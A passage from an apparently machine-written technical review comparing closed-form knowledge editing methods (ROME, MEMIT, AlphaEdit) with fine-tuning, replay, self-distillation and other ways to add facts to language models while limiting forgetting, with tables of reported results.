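Fine-tuning the layer that ROME edits, with a limit on the size of each weight change, stored each new fact about as reliably as ROME and caused no sudden collapse. But at any time the model remembered only a handful of its earlier edits. Closed-form edits therefore caused less forgetting in this experiment until the model collapsed.

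For both editing methods, the distance between the edited and original weights grew slowly and then jumped at the collapse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an edited layer eventually changes so much that the rest of the network can no longer use its output.

### Edits that disable a model

With ROME, a single edit could trigger the collapse. Gupta and colleagues found that such an edit also broke an unedited model, and that it moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. They called these disabling edits. MEMIT had none, since a fact that triggered its collapse late in a sequence did not break the model when it was edited in first.

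Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced disabling edits to the published code. ROME's formula uses k, the key averaged over random openings, throughout. The code instead used the key of the plain prompt, p, in two places:

ΔW = (v − Wp)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹p).

This probably matters because of the denominator. In the correct formula it is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is positive for every key. The mixed version, kᵀC⁻¹p, can be close to zero even when k and p are similar, because C⁻¹ magnifies small differences along directions that old keys rarely use. Dividing by such a small number makes the weight change very large.

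In the two-fact example with an added term of 0.01 I, a new fact could have the averaged key (0.98, 0.2) and the plain key (0.999, −0.04). The cosine between these keys is 0.97, but the denominator is 4.95 in the correct formula and only 0.17 in the mixed one. The mixed edit returns the wanted −1 for the plain prompt but changes the old answer from 1 to −10.5, whereas the correct edit lowers it only to 0.61. The mixed edit's result matches the researchers' finding that disabling edits did store their own facts.

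They corrected the code in two ways, one using the averaged key everywhere and the other using the plain key everywhere. The table shows the scores for GPT-J after 5,000 sequential edits.

| Version of ROME | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Averaged key throughout (r-ROME) | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |
| Plain key throughout (p-ROME) | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% |

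r-ROME and p-ROME both removed the sudden collapse, and the model retained nearly all 5,000 new facts, but gradual damage continued. GPT-J scores about 83% on neighbours before any editing. That score fell by more than 20 points with r-ROME and to near chance with p-ROME.

### Null-space editing over thousands of edits

AlphaEdit, which changes weights only along directions that a sample of old keys hardly uses, performed better in tests by its developers, Fang and colleagues. They stored 2,000 CounterFact facts in successive batches of 100.

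| Model | Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 92.2% | 72.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
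| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

AlphaEdit kept more neighbouring facts than the other methods, but its score on them still fell by 22 points in Llama 3 and 8 in GPT-J, although old answers shouldn't change according to its theorem. Llama 3 kept its original scores on six tests of general ability through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas its scores were approaching zero after 2,000 edits with other methods.

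*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) nearly reproduced the original scores for edited facts, paraphrases and neighbours after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives the share of edited facts for which the model preferred the new answer.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
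| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models also scored 47–51% on paraphrases and neighbours, which is chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits had used up the null space. They leave open whether GPT-J's later recovery is real. One reason to doubt it is that the standard error of the 97.8% score implies that the score covers all 10,000 facts, so the second 5,000 edits would have had to restore the first 5,000 facts. A measurement error at 5,000 edits seems at least as likely, and it could have affected the other models too.

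The decline in Llama 3's general ability doesn't depend on that measurement. Over the 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 out of 1, and its reading comprehension also got worse. The edited models often generated incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, when the probability scores looked excellent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the code was responsible.

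AlphaEdit's success also depended on the model. It stored 99.8% of 2,000 facts in Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, but scored 45% in Gemma 2, which normalizes the output of its feed-forward layers. AlphaEdit calculates its edits as if this output reached the hidden state unchanged. Phi-3 scored 49%, but it was near chance before editing too, so we can't conclude much from that test.

### Why the protection wears out

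AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate, so small changes to the old answers build up with every edit. A matrix C estimated before editing also leaves out the facts that earlier edits stored. In the earlier example, the matrix is (1, −2) and the third fact has the key (0.8, 0.6) and the value 1. If C contains only the first key, plus 0.01 I, storing the third fact with ROME leaves the first answer almost unchanged at 1.03 but moves the second from −1 to 0.85. Gradient descent on the third fact alone would move the second answer less, to 0.34. ROME avoids the directions that the original keys used, so it writes along the same little-used direction as the previous edit.

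The remedy is to add the keys of earlier edits to C, as AlphaEdit does with its K_p term. *BetaEdit* proves that this also keeps the total weight change smaller, as long as successive changes don't oppose one another. In Llama 3, general ability broke down once the total change became large. Doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000 slowed the growth of the weights but made the edits less successful.

The *BetaEdit* method adds back a penalty for changing old answers and recalculates the null space every 1,000 edits, with the earlier edits included. Its developers report that it still worked after 10,000 edits in Qwen3, GPT-J and Llama 3, by which point most existing methods had fallen to nearly zero on the stricter score. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists two other methods, EvoEdit and LOKI, that adapt the null-space approach to long sequences of edits.

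Even an up-to-date C treats facts as separate key-value pairs, but many facts depend on one another. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings. Each fact named the entity a certain number of places clockwise or anticlockwise from another. The model's hidden states reproduced the rings, which let it infer facts it had never seen.

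When the researchers used ROME to give one entity a new neighbour, the hidden states of other entities also moved. In some cases the ring disappeared, and the model became worse at recalling and inferring facts. The damage grew with the distance between the old and new neighbours on the ring. The researchers found similar distortions in pretrained Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the days of the week.

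This may explain why one edit can harm facts that the model infers from others. But moving an entity further around the ring probably also requires a larger residual, and the interference formula predicts more damage from larger residuals. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of linked facts from that of larger changes.

### Was fine-tuning tested fairly?

Early editing studies used fine-tuning as a baseline, and it usually did badly. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training procedure caused this. Those studies trained on each fact until the model had learned it and did not return to it afterwards, whereas ordinary fine-tuning passes repeatedly over the whole set of facts in mixed batches.

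They compared the two procedures on Llama 3, using 1,000 ZsRE facts in five groups. After training on one fact at a time, the model recalled 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. After repeated passes, it recalled 97–99% of every group. Repetition repaired the forgetting, as it did in the two-fact example.

General ability was still poor after repeated passes, at 39.3 compared with 57.3 before editing. Larger batches reduced this loss. Yang and colleagues also tried 160 locations in Llama 3 and found that training a single feed-forward matrix in a later layer did least harm. They then compared the resulting method with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on 3,000 edits, letting each model write its answers freely. The common alternative, teacher forcing, gives the model the earlier words of the correct answer while it predicts the later ones, which makes edits look more successful. These are the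 results on CounterFact:

| Model | Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | General ability (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | MEMIT | 71.9% | 48.5% | 19.3 (57.3) |
| Llama 3 (8B) | AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 39.9% | 54.1 (57.3) |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Fine-tuning | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.1 (57.3) |
| Mistral (7B) | MEMIT | 37.8% | 28.2% | 15.6 (44.8) |
| Mistral (7B) | AlphaEdit | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15.5 (44.8) |
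| Mistral (7B) | Fine-tuning | 99.7% | 39.5% | 41.5 (44.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | MEMIT | 68.4% | 40.9% | 44.0 (58.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | AlphaEdit | 32.2% | 18.1% | 17.5 (58.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Fine-tuning | 99.7% | 11.8% | 58.5 (58.5) |

Fine-tuning stored the facts reliably and preserved general ability, but its results on paraphrases were mixed. CounterFact's paraphrases add irrelevant text before the prompt, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit prepare for this by putting random openings before the prompts they edit. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning did better than both methods when it also trained on such openings. In a larger test, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on 100,000 ZsRE facts. The model then answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the paraphrases correctly, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

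This comparison also favours fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could revisit all the new facts during training while the editors received them in sequence. For facts that arrive over time, Yang and colleagues propose retraining on the accumulated set, a form of replay. They also chose which matrix to train by testing locations on ZsRE, and they didn't measure neighbouring facts. Their tests of general ability include factual questions, but few of these are likely to have keys close to those of the edited facts, where the interference formula predicts the most damage.

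*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic facts. Its dataset, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 questions based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024, divided into eight periods. In Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, ROME, r-ROME and MEMIT all collapsed within the first few hundred updates, so r-ROME's fix to the code doesn't guarantee stability in every model. Because the WikiBigEdit updates were real changes, the false statements in CounterFact can't be the only cause of collapse.

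Averaged over five models, LoRA fine-tuning with ten epochs on each period's facts did better than the editing methods. It worked well for about 100,000 updates, but its accuracy eventually fell to the level before any updates, or lower. Blending each period's LoRA correction with the previous ones largely prevented this decline. Looking up stored questions and answers and adding them to the prompt was far more accurate than either approach, but took up to twice the computing time per answer. This method avoids interference in the weights because it doesn't change them. Thede and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

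*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that well-tuned fine-tuning beat specialised methods in nearly every comparison on edits written as free text rather than short factual statements. It attributes fine-tuning's earlier failures to poor settings, but says good results require careful choices.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence in favour of editing. It compares editing with fine-tuning in LLaDA, a model that fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. When the researchers constrained fine-tuning to do about as little harm to unrelated abilities as editing, editing carried over to paraphrases much better. After 500 CounterFact edits, the general ability score was 76.2, compared with 76.3 originally. This is a fairer comparison of side effects than most, but 500 edits is well below the number at which AlphaEdit's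 scores fell in the reproduction study.

### Do edits survive later training?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that later fine-tuning removed edited facts much more easily than facts from pretraining. Freezing the edited layers considerably improved retention of the edited facts.

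According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), AlphaEdit's facts are vulnerable to fine-tuning because they lie along directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Fine-tuning can change the weights in those directions without making the model worse at anything else, so its loss doesn't penalize the changes. The same study found a few exceptions. For example, after 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the success of the edits by 3.4 percentage points.

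### Choosing between the two

Closed-form edits are the better tool for correcting up to a few hundred facts about named subjects when similar facts must be preserved and no old training data is available. Suitable methods are r-ROME and null-space methods that also protect earlier edits. Either should be tested first on the model in question, since results on Llama 3 did not carry over to Mistral or Gemma 2. The evidence for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 and GPT-J extends to about 2,000 or 3,000 edits.

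Gradient training is better suited to thousands of facts that are available together, or to information written as ordinary text. It should go through the facts repeatedly in mixed batches, and the developer should check neighbouring facts separately, because a model can lose them and still score well on general ability.

With either method, a developer who keeps a list of all the changes can periodically return to the original weights and store the whole list at once. Errors then don't accumulate across rounds, and the estimate of C matches the model being edited. Meng and colleagues stored 10,000 facts in GPT-J this way with MEMIT. A fair comparison would give fine-tuning and editing the same list and starting weights, then score both on free answers and neighbouring facts.

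## What lets gradient descent learn new facts and keep the old?

A closed-form edit protects old facts because its formula includes a sample of old keys, whereas the loss in ordinary fine-tuning includes only the new facts. To keep the old facts, a developer has to include some information about them in training or limit which weights the new facts can change.

### Replaying old text

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so the old facts stay in training. As in the two-fact example, if the answer to an old fact drifts, it produces a residual, and the resulting gradient pushes the answer back.

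Few developers who fine-tune a model have its pretraining text, but a language model can generate similar text itself. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, let it generate text, and add a second term to the loss:

L = L_new + λL_replay.

They tried two versions of L_replay. One is the usual next-token loss on the generated text. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the frozen copy's probability for a token and q is the current model's. It is zero when the two models make the same predictions. On text that the frozen copy generated, both versions have the same gradient on average, but the next-token loss has a noisier gradient because it uses only the token the copy sampled at each position.

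Penalising changes in old predictions helps gradient descent preserve stored facts, as the matrix C does for an edit. In a linear memory with fixed keys and squared errors, this penalty gives the objective λ Σ‖ΔWkᵢ‖² + ‖(W + ΔW)K − V‖². MEMIT's formula gives the exact minimum of this objective, and gradient descent reaches the same minimum step by step.

Marek and colleagues first trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, the model lost each task as it learned the next, but it kept all four when it replayed examples generated by its earlier copies. They then trained a model with 205 million weights on general web text and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. The KL penalty worked as well on generated text as on real pretraining text, and the next-token loss was only slightly worse.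 LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

Their largest test used a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights that had already been trained to follow instructions. Given only the marker that opens a document, it still produced text like its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract and some Python code. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The KL penalty almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three exams in science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well with text from another model's pretraining data. With the next-token loss, that text caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because it was new to Llama.

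Replay also changes the effect of the learning rate. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small English models on Spanish, lower rates caused less forgetting but needed more steps to reach the same Spanish loss. Once the rate was very low, reducing it further increased the number of steps in inverse proportion without reducing forgetting. This fits the linear memory, where a lower rate takes more steps to reach the same weights. The extra forgetting at high rates probably comes from large steps in a nonlinear network. With replay, the model could train at a high rate and reach the target loss much faster with little forgetting.

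These tests don't show whether replay protects a particular obscure fact, because they measured average loss and exam scores, and a batch of generated text mentions only a tiny part of what a model has stored. The earlier tests showed that even replay can't make room in a model that is already full.

### Why penalties on the weights mostly slow forgetting

A simpler way to protect old facts is to keep the weights close to their old values. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with replay by analysing a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. In this model, each prompt token adds an amount to every answer's score, in proportion to the attention the token receives. Training moves these amounts towards targets that depend on how often the token and the answer occur together in the data.

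If later training uses only new data, the target depends only on that data, and a token that occurs in both old and new facts, such as a shared surname, loses its old associations. Replay changes the target by mixing old text into the training data. If a share α of the text is new, the target is based on a mixture of the new frequencies, with weight α, and the old ones, with weight 1 − α.

A weight penalty leaves the data unchanged and adds

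(k/2) Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the loss, where θᵢ* is the value of weight i before fine-tuning, ωᵢ is its importance and k sets the strength. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known method from 2017, estimates the importance from how sensitively the old predictions depend on each weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that such penalties change how fast the model forgets but not where training ends. This is an approximation. The penalty does shift the end point, but they argue that the shift is negligible because its size is limited by a token's least important weight.

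The two-fact example shows what happens when the shift isn't negligible. With equal importance for both weights and k = 1, training ends at (0.52, −0.64), the same point gradient descent reached after its first step in the earlier table. There, the model's answer is 0.52 for the old fact and −0.2 for the new one. A stronger penalty stops training earlier on the same line, and a weaker one stops it later, so the model keeps more of the old fact only by learning less of the new one.

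EWC can do better if the old facts depend on only some of the weights. The old key here is (1, 0), so the old answer depends only on the first weight. EWC would hold that weight, leave the second free and reach (1, −2). But if we rotate both keys by 45 degrees, the old answer depends equally on both weights, so EWC gives them equal importance and reduces to the simple distance penalty. Key overlap depends on combinations of weights, which appear in the off-diagonal entries of C but can't be expressed by a single importance value per weight.

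Wang and colleagues tested their prediction on larger transformers, pretraining them on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then training them on biographies of 20,000 others. EWC slowed the early forgetting, but the model ended up keeping no more old knowledge than it did without EWC. Replay preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge even when it made up only 10% of the training text. For the same amount of text, replaying one biography of every person from pretraining worked noticeably better than replaying two biographies of half of them. This suggests that replay mainly protects the facts it contains, as in a linear memory, where it protects only the directions that the replayed keys use.

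### Generating the facts that are most at risk

If coverage matters, generated text should include the old facts that the new ones are likely to damage. STOC, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, uses the new training text to find them. It runs each new example through the model and averages the attention each token receives across all layers and heads. It then prompts the pretrained model with the snippet that received the most attention. After a filter removes near-duplicates, the continuations become replay text.

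In their theory, tokens that narrow down the possible answers, such as names, receive more attention than tokens like "the". These snippets therefore tend to elicit facts that share informative tokens with the new ones, and the keys of the two sets of facts probably overlap.

They compared STOC with random snippets and with LAMOL, a 2020 method that prompts the model with a special token. The table shows how often Pythia, a model with 160 million weights, still got the first token of an old answer right. A model of this size got about 95% right after pretraining. In every row, Pythia learned the new facts with 93–95% accuracy.

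| Source of replay text | Old facts, half the training text new | Old facts, 90% of the training text new |
|---|---|---|
| Random snippets as prompts | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| LAMOL | 21.0% | 12.9% |
| STOC | 55.9% | 22.0% |
| STOC, first six layers frozen | 59.1% | 44.8% |

LAMOL's low scores are a reason for caution about using unprompted replay to keep individual facts. Marek and colleagues' KL penalty might do better on the same text, but nobody has compared them. Freezing the early layers helped most when there was little replay. Those layers help produce the keys, so freezing them keeps the old keys from moving.

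On real facts, the gains were smaller. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights on ZsRE questions, STOC raised accuracy on old knowledge from 34.6% to 37.5%, while accuracy on new facts fell from 63.3% to 62.6%. They also trained two models on a billion tokens of legal text and tested them on the non-law subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Without replay, both scored 22–24%, about the same as guessing. With STOC, the smaller model scored 40.2% and the larger 42.5%, and both also did better on law.

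### Holding the model's predictions in place

Kaplan and colleagues used a penalty on predictions without generating any text. In their method, self-distillation, the model trains on known facts for one epoch, and a frozen copy from that point becomes the teacher. Training then continues on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

L = L_task + λτ² KL(p ‖ q),

averaged over the tokens in the batch. Here L_task is the usual next-token loss, and p and q are the predictions of the teacher and the current model. Both models divide their scores by the temperature τ before the softmax. A temperature below 1 gives more weight to the most likely answers. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

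The model can learn a new fact even though the penalty pulls it back towards a teacher that doesn't know it. For a one-token answer a and a temperature of 1, the ordinary loss raises the score of a in proportion to 1 − q_a, and the penalty changes it in proportion to p_a − q_a. With λ = 1, the two cancel when q_a = (1 + p_a)/2. If the teacher gives the new answer almost no probability, training stops raising its probability at about 50%, whereas the ordinary loss keeps raising it towards 100%. With τ = 0.5, the balance is between 50% and 63%. That is enough to make the new answer the most likely one, but the residual disappears much sooner than with the ordinary loss.

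The penalty also preserves part of the teacher's ranking of the other answers. In ordinary training, a step that removes the model's first guess for Bergadena also lowers Milan's score for "Italy". Self-distillation keeps about half of that guess's former probability, so Milan's score falls less.

In the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with methods that act on the weights. The table shows each method's best setting for the small Qwen 2.5 model. Old facts are well-known facts that were not in the training set.

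| Method | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Accuracy on old facts had peaked at about 93%, so self-distillation cut the drop from about 15 points to 2. With self-distillation, the larger Qwen and Llama models ended at about 95% on old facts, compared with 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation also preserved more of the maybe-known facts, which are easier to lose. The small model ended at about 58% on them instead of 43%.

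Weight penalties show the same trade-off as the two-fact example. When the researchers made EWC much stronger, accuracy on old facts rose to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues explain that a weight penalty limits the size of each update, and that size doesn't depend on the old key, so the penalty restrains harmless updates as much as harmful ones. LoRA limits the rank of the change, but a low-rank change can still point along the old keys.

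The test put EWC at a disadvantage because its importance values should come from the data that taught the model the old knowledge. Without the pretraining text, Kaplan and colleagues estimated them from the known facts in the training set. Self-distillation used the same known facts, though, and worked better.

In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position (0.05% of the vocabulary) kept the loss on old facts to about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, the same as without a penalty. Interference changes the scores of competing answers, here countries, which are among the most likely tokens.

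The choice of teacher also matters. With the model from before any fine-tuning as the teacher, new facts took longer to learn and accuracy on old facts was lowest, probably because the penalty hindered learning of the question format too. A teacher from later than the first epoch had already lost some old facts, so the model trained with it lost them as well.

The penalty never includes the old facts used for testing. It limits the push from each new fact and keeps the predictions for known facts in the batch steady. This helps other old facts only if their keys are similar. The experiment was a favourable case because half of its training set was known facts from the same four types of question.

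### Training only some of the weights

If a model only has to learn a task, it doesn't need the new facts in its training data. Kaplan and colleagues trained some parts of the small Qwen model on the same training set and froze the rest.

| Weights trained | Old facts | New facts | Known training facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 78.2% | 94.1% | 99.7% |
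| Feed-forward input matrices only | 88.3% | 24.2% | 97.7% |
| Feed-forward output matrices only | 91.8% | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| Attention only | 93.1% | 1.0% | 94.6% |

Training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training everything. Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts and taught the model the right answer format, but almost none of the new facts. Across the rows, the model forgot more when it learned more, so freezing layers mostly trades new learning for less forgetting, as a weight penalty does.

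The result for attention may not hold in every model. In their discussion of larger models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, and that only training a single matrix in it does. This contradicts the figures in the table, and Kaplan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also tested both their methods on the 15,000 Alpaca instructions. They measured answer quality by having another language model compare the answers with reference answers to 200 instructions.

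| Training on Alpaca | Old facts | Answers preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

With both methods, the model answered more questions about old facts correctly after training than before. The test had only 229 such questions, so self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning differ by about 13 questions, and self-distillation and attention-only training by about two. The untrained model's quality score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% in repeated tests, so self-distillation's small quality advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may be chance. Attention-only training probably does lower quality somewhat.

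### Steering the gradient away from old facts

The methods so far change the loss function or freeze whole groups of weights. Gradient projection keeps the loss function and removes the harmful part of each step. To first order, a small step on new data changes the loss on an old question by −η times the inner product of the two gradients, so a negative inner product raises the loss. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested how well this predicts forgetting. They fine-tuned models on exam questions the models had got wrong, then retested the questions the models had got right. On MMLU, among old questions with a negative inner product, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights forgot 48.9% of the third with the most negative values and 1.4% of the third with values closest to zero.

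Orthogonal gradient descent stores the gradients of old examples and subtracts from each new gradient its components along the stored ones. In the two-fact example, only the second weight then changes, and training ends at the weights (1, −2), which store both facts. This is the gradient version of a null-space edit. Each step closes only 64% as much of the gap to the new answer as an ordinary gradient step would. This fraction is 1 − c², which shrinks towards zero as the keys become more alike.

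The main obstacle is storage, because each stored gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), N gradients of length d take up N × d numbers, and every step requires as many multiplications. For 1,000 old facts and 1.5 billion weights, the stored gradients take up about 6 terabytes at four bytes per number. *FOGO* (2026) also calls the method prohibitive for large models.

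Some versions use less memory by storing only a summary of the old gradients. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) describes one, Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), which keeps just enough of the old gradients' main directions to cover 95% of their squared size. New steps can still change the old answers along the directions it leaves out.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues compared these methods on the same model and exam:

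| Method | New questions learned | Old questions forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 21.4% |
| EWC | 24.2% | 20.3% |
| GPM | 24.4% | 17.4% |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 18.9% | 0.7% |
| Collaborative Parameter Learning | 24.8% | 0.0% |

Orthogonal gradient descent almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned about a quarter fewer new questions. GPM let the model learn normally but prevented little forgetting. The researchers' own method, Collaborative Parameter Learning, compares the old and new gradients weight by weight and freezes every weight where they have opposite signs. Its perfect score depends on having all the old questions during training. A developer who has only a sample needs to know how well the method protects questions outside that sample.

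These methods may work for a different reason than the inner product suggests. Once a model has learned an old fact, its gradient for that fact is close to zero, so the new gradient has little to conflict with. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that projection helps mainly by keeping updates away from directions in which the old loss curves steeply. In a linear memory, the old loss curves only along the old key, so both explanations amount to removing key overlap, which O-LoRA doesn't do directly.

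### Writing each fact to a few memory slots

Another approach is to build a network in which different inputs seldom activate the same keys. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaces one of the 22 feed-forward layers. The memory layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, it does four separate lookups, each finding the 32 keys that best match the input, and returns a weighted sum of their values. Unlike in an ordinary feed-forward layer, two inputs often activate entirely different slots, and then they don't interfere at all.

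This wasn't enough by itself. When Lin and colleagues trained all the slots that the new text used, the model still forgot a lot, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore gave each slot a score borrowed from document search:

(share of this batch's lookups that use the slot) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1)),

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A high score means that the new text uses the slot often and other text seldom does. For each batch, training changed only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots. The keys and the rest of the model stayed frozen, so the old keys could not move.

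The model then learned 1,000 TriviaQA facts one at a time, with each batch containing paraphrases of a single fact. The researchers tested its old knowledge on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, but only 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well.

These are relative losses from a low starting point. The ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions when training was too weak to change it. Lin and colleagues also trained each method with the optimiser that suited it best, which was AdamW for the baselines and plain gradient descent for sparse memory. Sparse memory still forgot less when all the methods used AdamW. Ordinary fine-tuning forgot less with plain gradient descent, but it also learned less.

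As with C, the protection depends on the sample. When the researchers ranked slots against the TriviaQA facts instead of web text, the model forgot significantly more. They also found that a fact's paraphrases and question typically shared 100 to 500 slots, and that training 25 to 100 slots was enough for the model to answer the example questions they show.

Few existing models have memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 by replacing three feed-forward layers and training the new layers on general conversations. The model then learned TriviaQA facts quickly and kept its other abilities better than an ordinarily fine-tuned model did. But replacing the layers discards their weights, which may have stored facts, so the model may lose old facts before it learns any new ones.

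### What each method costs

| Method | Information about old facts | Extra computing | Ability to learn new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored text | Old text that covers the facts to protect | An extra batch per step, a quarter of the normal size in most of Marek and colleagues' tests | Little loss if the model has spare capacity |
| Replay of generated text | The original model | The same, plus generating the text and running a frozen copy for a KL penalty | As above |
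| Self-distillation | A frozen copy, and known facts in the batch | One pass through the frozen copy per batch | About 1 point lower, and slightly slower |
| EWC | Data for estimating importance | Small | Falls sharply when the penalty is strong enough to help |
| Attention-only training | None | Less than full training | Almost none |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | A gradient for every old example | Very large | About a quarter lower |
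| Sparse memory | Counts of slot use on ordinary text | Small | No loss measured, but the model needs memory layers |

If a developer doesn't want the model to learn the new facts, attention-only training needs the fewest resources, provided the developer tests that model and finds that it keeps the old facts. If the developer does want the new facts, self-distillation has the best evidence on factual questions and needs no pretraining text. Replay has the advantage when the developer can name the facts to protect, because those facts can go directly into the training data.

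The figures for replay, self-distillation and sparse memory come from different models, facts and measures of forgetting, so they don't show which method works best. Self-distillation reduces the residual in the interference formula, sparse memory reduces the overlap, and replay corrects the damage afterwards, so a developer could combine them. The only such combination with measurements is STOC with frozen early layers, which preserved more old facts than STOC alone.
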